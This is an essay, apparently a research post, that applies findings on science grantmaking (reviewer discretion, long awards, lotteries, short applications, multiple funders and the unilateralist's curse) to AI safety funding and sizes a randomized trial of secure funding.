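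Giving individuals more discretion should work reasonably well in AI safety. ARPA-E's program officers were experts who could compare all the proposals for one technical goal, and the projects they chose did about as well as those the review scores favored. Many AI safety grantmakers have similar expertise, but they may lack time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of SFF's 2026 evaluators says SFF asked evaluators to skim and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, which allows 18 to 24 seconds each. The evaluator read none of the applications in full and thought some colleagues had entered valuations that didn't match their views. SFF replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications. That allows 36 minutes each if they keep to the planned 30 hours, though the evaluator says the work took much longer.

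Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by letting evaluators skip subjects they don't know. Favoritism is harder to prevent, though funders can require evaluators to disclose friendships and publish their reasons. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where people can build a public record of grant reviews before anyone gives them a budget. Readers could see from this record who writes thoughtful reviews, but to learn who has good judgment, someone would have to compare the reviews with what the projects later achieved.

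### Long awards for people without tenure

In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. Independent AI safety researchers also lack tenure, but a grant may pay their whole salary, so a longer grant gives them a longer job. The effect on them could therefore be larger than it was for untenured professors, though nobody has tested this.

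Choosing the right people would be harder than it was for the Howard Hughes institute, which picked scientists with long records of important work. AI safety also changes quickly, so a five-year plan could soon be obsolete, although this matters less if grantees can change topics. Awards of two or three years may be a sensible compromise, and Coefficient already makes them to established organizations. Its staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. A newcomer with a six-month grant has much less security and probably more reason to choose a low-risk project.

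### Lotteries and fast grants

A lottery makes sense if reviewers can't judge which borderline proposals are better, and AI may be making proposals harder to tell apart. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that about 5 percent of proposals now fall below a 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in previous years. If weak ideas are written up as polished proposals, scores are a less reliable measure of the ideas.

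The same tools make it easy to enter a lottery many times. If every fundable proposal has a 10 percent chance, someone who submits ten has a 65 percent chance of winning at least one grant. A funder would need to allow only one entry per person, which is fairly easy to enforce in a small field. Instead of drawing lots, a funder that can't decide between two ideas can pay for a cheap one-month pilot of each and then continue the better one. Since most of the field's money doesn't go through open applications, there is often no pool of proposals to draw from. Lotteries may be most useful in AI safety for measuring what grants achieve.

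Short applications save time in any field, and AI safety has more reason to use them because a mistaken grant to a small pilot wastes little money, while delay may do a lot of harm. SFF's critic argues that its long form wastes applicants' time and stops promising projects from applying at all. SFF replied that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would compete with careful ones for evaluators' attention. Both are probably right, and SFF's concern is becoming more serious now that anyone can produce a passable short proposal in minutes.

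A conversation is harder to fake. The anonymous regrantor has at least a short call with most grantees. In September 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced it would use checks such as interviews for some higher-risk awards.

Funders could also let AI sort applications, but one recent attempt went badly. CRANE, the organization behind a British cybersecurity call, used AI to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess every application, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports.

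*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) tested six openly available models on 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores correlated at only 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, rejecting the half that such a model scores lowest would remove about a third of the tenth that reviewers score highest. The models tested were fairly small, and today's best ones may do better. Human reviewers didn't agree much with one another either. The average correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers and 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. A model like this could be useful as an extra opinion, but funders shouldn't let it reject applications on its own.

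### Grant size and variety among funders

Studies of laboratories suggest that output usually grows more slowly than funding, unless fixed costs are high. That favors small first grants for AI safety projects that need little more than a salary and some computing power. The studies are weaker evidence about research on the largest models, or about organizations with dozens of staff, because they mostly covered individual researchers.

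Large funders also have a practical reason to make large grants. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At $50,000 each, that would take more than 600 grants, or about 12 a week. Lewars argues that one funder can't be good at both $100,000 grants and $100 million ones, because they need different timelines, checks and tolerance for risk. If so, a large funder would do better to pay smaller funders to make small grants than to stop funding small grants altogether.

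The argument for a variety of funders should apply well to AI safety, because a rejected applicant has few alternatives. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also try to get less than half of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another funder can let them accept about one more dollar from Coefficient's main donors.

Lewars would prefer two funders of Coefficient's size to one twice as big, but acknowledges that new funders might poach experienced staff, make worse grants at first, or pay for the same project twice. They might also hire people with the same views as existing funders. Lewars runs a firm that advises donors and manages its own fund, and discloses this as a conflict of interest.

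More funders won't help with projects that nobody proposes. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that an ordinary application requires one person to spot a gap in the field, design a project and be the right person to run it. The think tank IFP separates these roles. It pays $10,000 for a project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, then helps find someone to lead the project. This could bring in ideas from people who can't leave their jobs, though IFP still decides which ideas to develop.

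### How well each finding transfers

| Finding | Strength of original evidence | Likely transfer to AI safety | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panels penalize risky or very novel work | Moderate | Partial | Few funders average panel scores, but applicants still have reason to please the largest funder |
| Experts with discretion choose about as well as review scores do | Weak to moderate | Good, if they have enough time | Grantmakers know the field, but they also know the applicants |
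| Secure, long awards encourage exploration | Moderate for the whole Howard Hughes package, weak for length alone | Plausible but untested | A grant may pay a researcher's whole salary |
| Lotteries among borderline proposals lose little quality | Moderate | Partial | Scores are noisy, but pilots may be a better way to choose |
| Short applications save time | Strong for time saved, weak for better research | Good, with limits on careless entries | Pilots are cheap and delay may be costly |
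| Output grows more slowly than grant size | Moderate, mostly from correlations | Good for small projects, poor for work on large models | Fixed costs vary widely |
| Independent funders support more unusual ideas | Mostly theory and examples | Good | Rejected applicants have few alternatives |

### When a failed project can do harm

The case for risk-taking assumes that a failure costs only the grant, so it holds only when the bad outcomes are limited. The risky project in the earlier scoring example had an expected value of 10, but adding a 5 percent chance of damage worth 300 would lower that to −5. Venture capital is a poor guide to such projects because an investor can lose no more than the investment, while a harmful AI project could hurt people who had no part in the decision.

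Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why independent funders can make this problem worse. If several people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits will decide what happens, even if all of them mean well. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one does is

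1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten funders each have an independent 5 percent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single funder. The same arithmetic is behind the earlier argument for variety, where having ten independent funders made a good but unusual idea much more likely to find support.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share information, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. They can also raise their own standards for acting. In one example, four people who can each act alone should do so only if they estimate the action's value to be at least about one standard deviation above zero.

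A funder might also require a second funder's support. With ten funders, this would cut a harmful project's chance of funding from 40 percent to about 9 percent. But it would also cut the chance for a good project that most funders dislike, from 89 to 62 percent if each funder has a 20 percent chance of supporting it. With 20 such good projects for every harmful one, the rule is worthwhile only if a harmful project does at least 17 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may be true of a project that could reveal how to build a dangerous system, but it is very unlikely for a training course or a survey of AI policy, and most grants carry no such danger.

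*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that unilateral action has usually helped, citing examples such as Semmelweis's promotion of handwashing. It recommends arguing from specific harms instead of a general rule of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor their rule, but they suspect that people remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. Commenters on the reply add that new technologies increasingly have irreversible effects, so the past may be a poor guide.

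Lewars accepts that the curse is a serious objection to having more funders in AI safety, but argues that a lone funder can also make a harmful grant, with no peer to dissuade it. One commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post thinks Coefficient has already made one, calling its past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Lewars expects fewer than 15 large funders and thinks the danger is small if they consult each other. Having so few funders wouldn't be enough protection, because the chance of a harmful grant in the earlier example rises to 54 percent with 15 independent funders. Consultation would help only if it sometimes changed funders' minds.

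Consulting other funders shouldn't give each of them a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when anyone can block an action. If each of ten funders had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, about 40 percent of good projects would be blocked. Interpretability would do much worse, since at least one regrantor already considers most of it harmful. A better procedure is to judge a proposal's merit independently first, and then ask other funders only whether they know of a specific way it could cause serious harm. This keeps most of the benefit of independent judgment.

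### A trial that AI safety funders could run

The most useful trial would test a question that evidence from other fields leaves open, such as whether secure funding leads researchers without tenure to take more risks. A funder could pick 160 researchers it is willing to support and randomly divide them into two groups. Everyone would get $100,000 for the first year. The funder would then hold a demanding review of one group and end half its grants. It would guarantee the other group a second year from the start.

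After three years, experts who don't know which arm each researcher was in would judge whether the work succeeded. The funder should define success in advance, perhaps as a result that an unconnected group has used in its own research. Because people disagree about what helps, the experts should include some who doubt the value of the main approaches.

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of grants needed in each arm is about

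n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent requires about 80 grants per arm (7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04). Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent requires about 290 per arm.

The trial would cost $28 million, or about 1.5 percent of the field's expected philanthropic funding in 2026, with $12 million going to the first arm and $16 million to the second. If the success rates were 20 and 40 percent, each success would cost $750,000 in the first arm and $500,000 in the second. If the guarantee raised the rate to only 27 percent, the cost per success would be about the same in both arms. Detecting an improvement that small would take more than 600 grants per arm, so a trial with 80 per arm could easily miss a worthwhile benefit.

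By Manifund's count, it made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient made 226. Either could find 160 participants within a year or two if enough of its grants were suitable, though Manifund would have to use much smaller grants. SFF made 89, so it would need about two years even if every grantee took part.

Two other problems could raise the number of grants required. If a quarter of the researchers in the first arm found equally secure money elsewhere, that arm's success rate would rise to 25 percent and the trial would need about 150 grants per arm. If the experts misjudged one project in ten, the measured rates would be 26 and 42 percent, and the trial would need about 134 grants per arm. A funder that expects AI to transform society within three years can't wait for the trial's results. It could instead check after six months whether researchers with a guaranteed second year had chosen riskier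 projects.

### What a small funder could learn

A funder that makes 20 grants a year can't compare success rates, but it can check its own forecasts. Suppose its reviewers give each project a 40 percent chance of success, so they expect eight successes. If three or fewer succeed, the reviewers were almost certainly too optimistic, because so few would succeed less than 2 percent of the time if the forecasts were accurate (assuming the projects succeed or fail independently).

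The funder could also write to rejected applicants a year later to ask whether their projects went ahead without the grant. Asking 50 of them would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the share that went ahead is closer to a fifth or a half. The funder should follow up with people who don't reply, since those whose projects never started may be less likely to answer.

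Funders can run experiments on applications without making extra grants. In a round the size of the recent one on grantmaking.ai, they could ask a random half of the applicants about potential impact and the other half about feasibility. They could then detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of proposals that independent experts considered risky. In a smaller round, they could use the experts' average ratings instead, as in the INSPIRE comparison.

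Funders can also test AI on old applications. UKRI plans to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions it made, which puts no current applicant at risk. A small funder could do the same cheaply. Agreement with past decisions wouldn't show that the AI was right, so the funder should also check whether the funded projects the AI rated highest did better than the other funded projects.

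Small funders could learn much more if they all used the same application questions and definition of success. Three funders that each made 27 grants a year, as Schmidt Sciences did in 2025, could together award the 160 grants in the trial in about two years, instead of the six that one of them would need alone.
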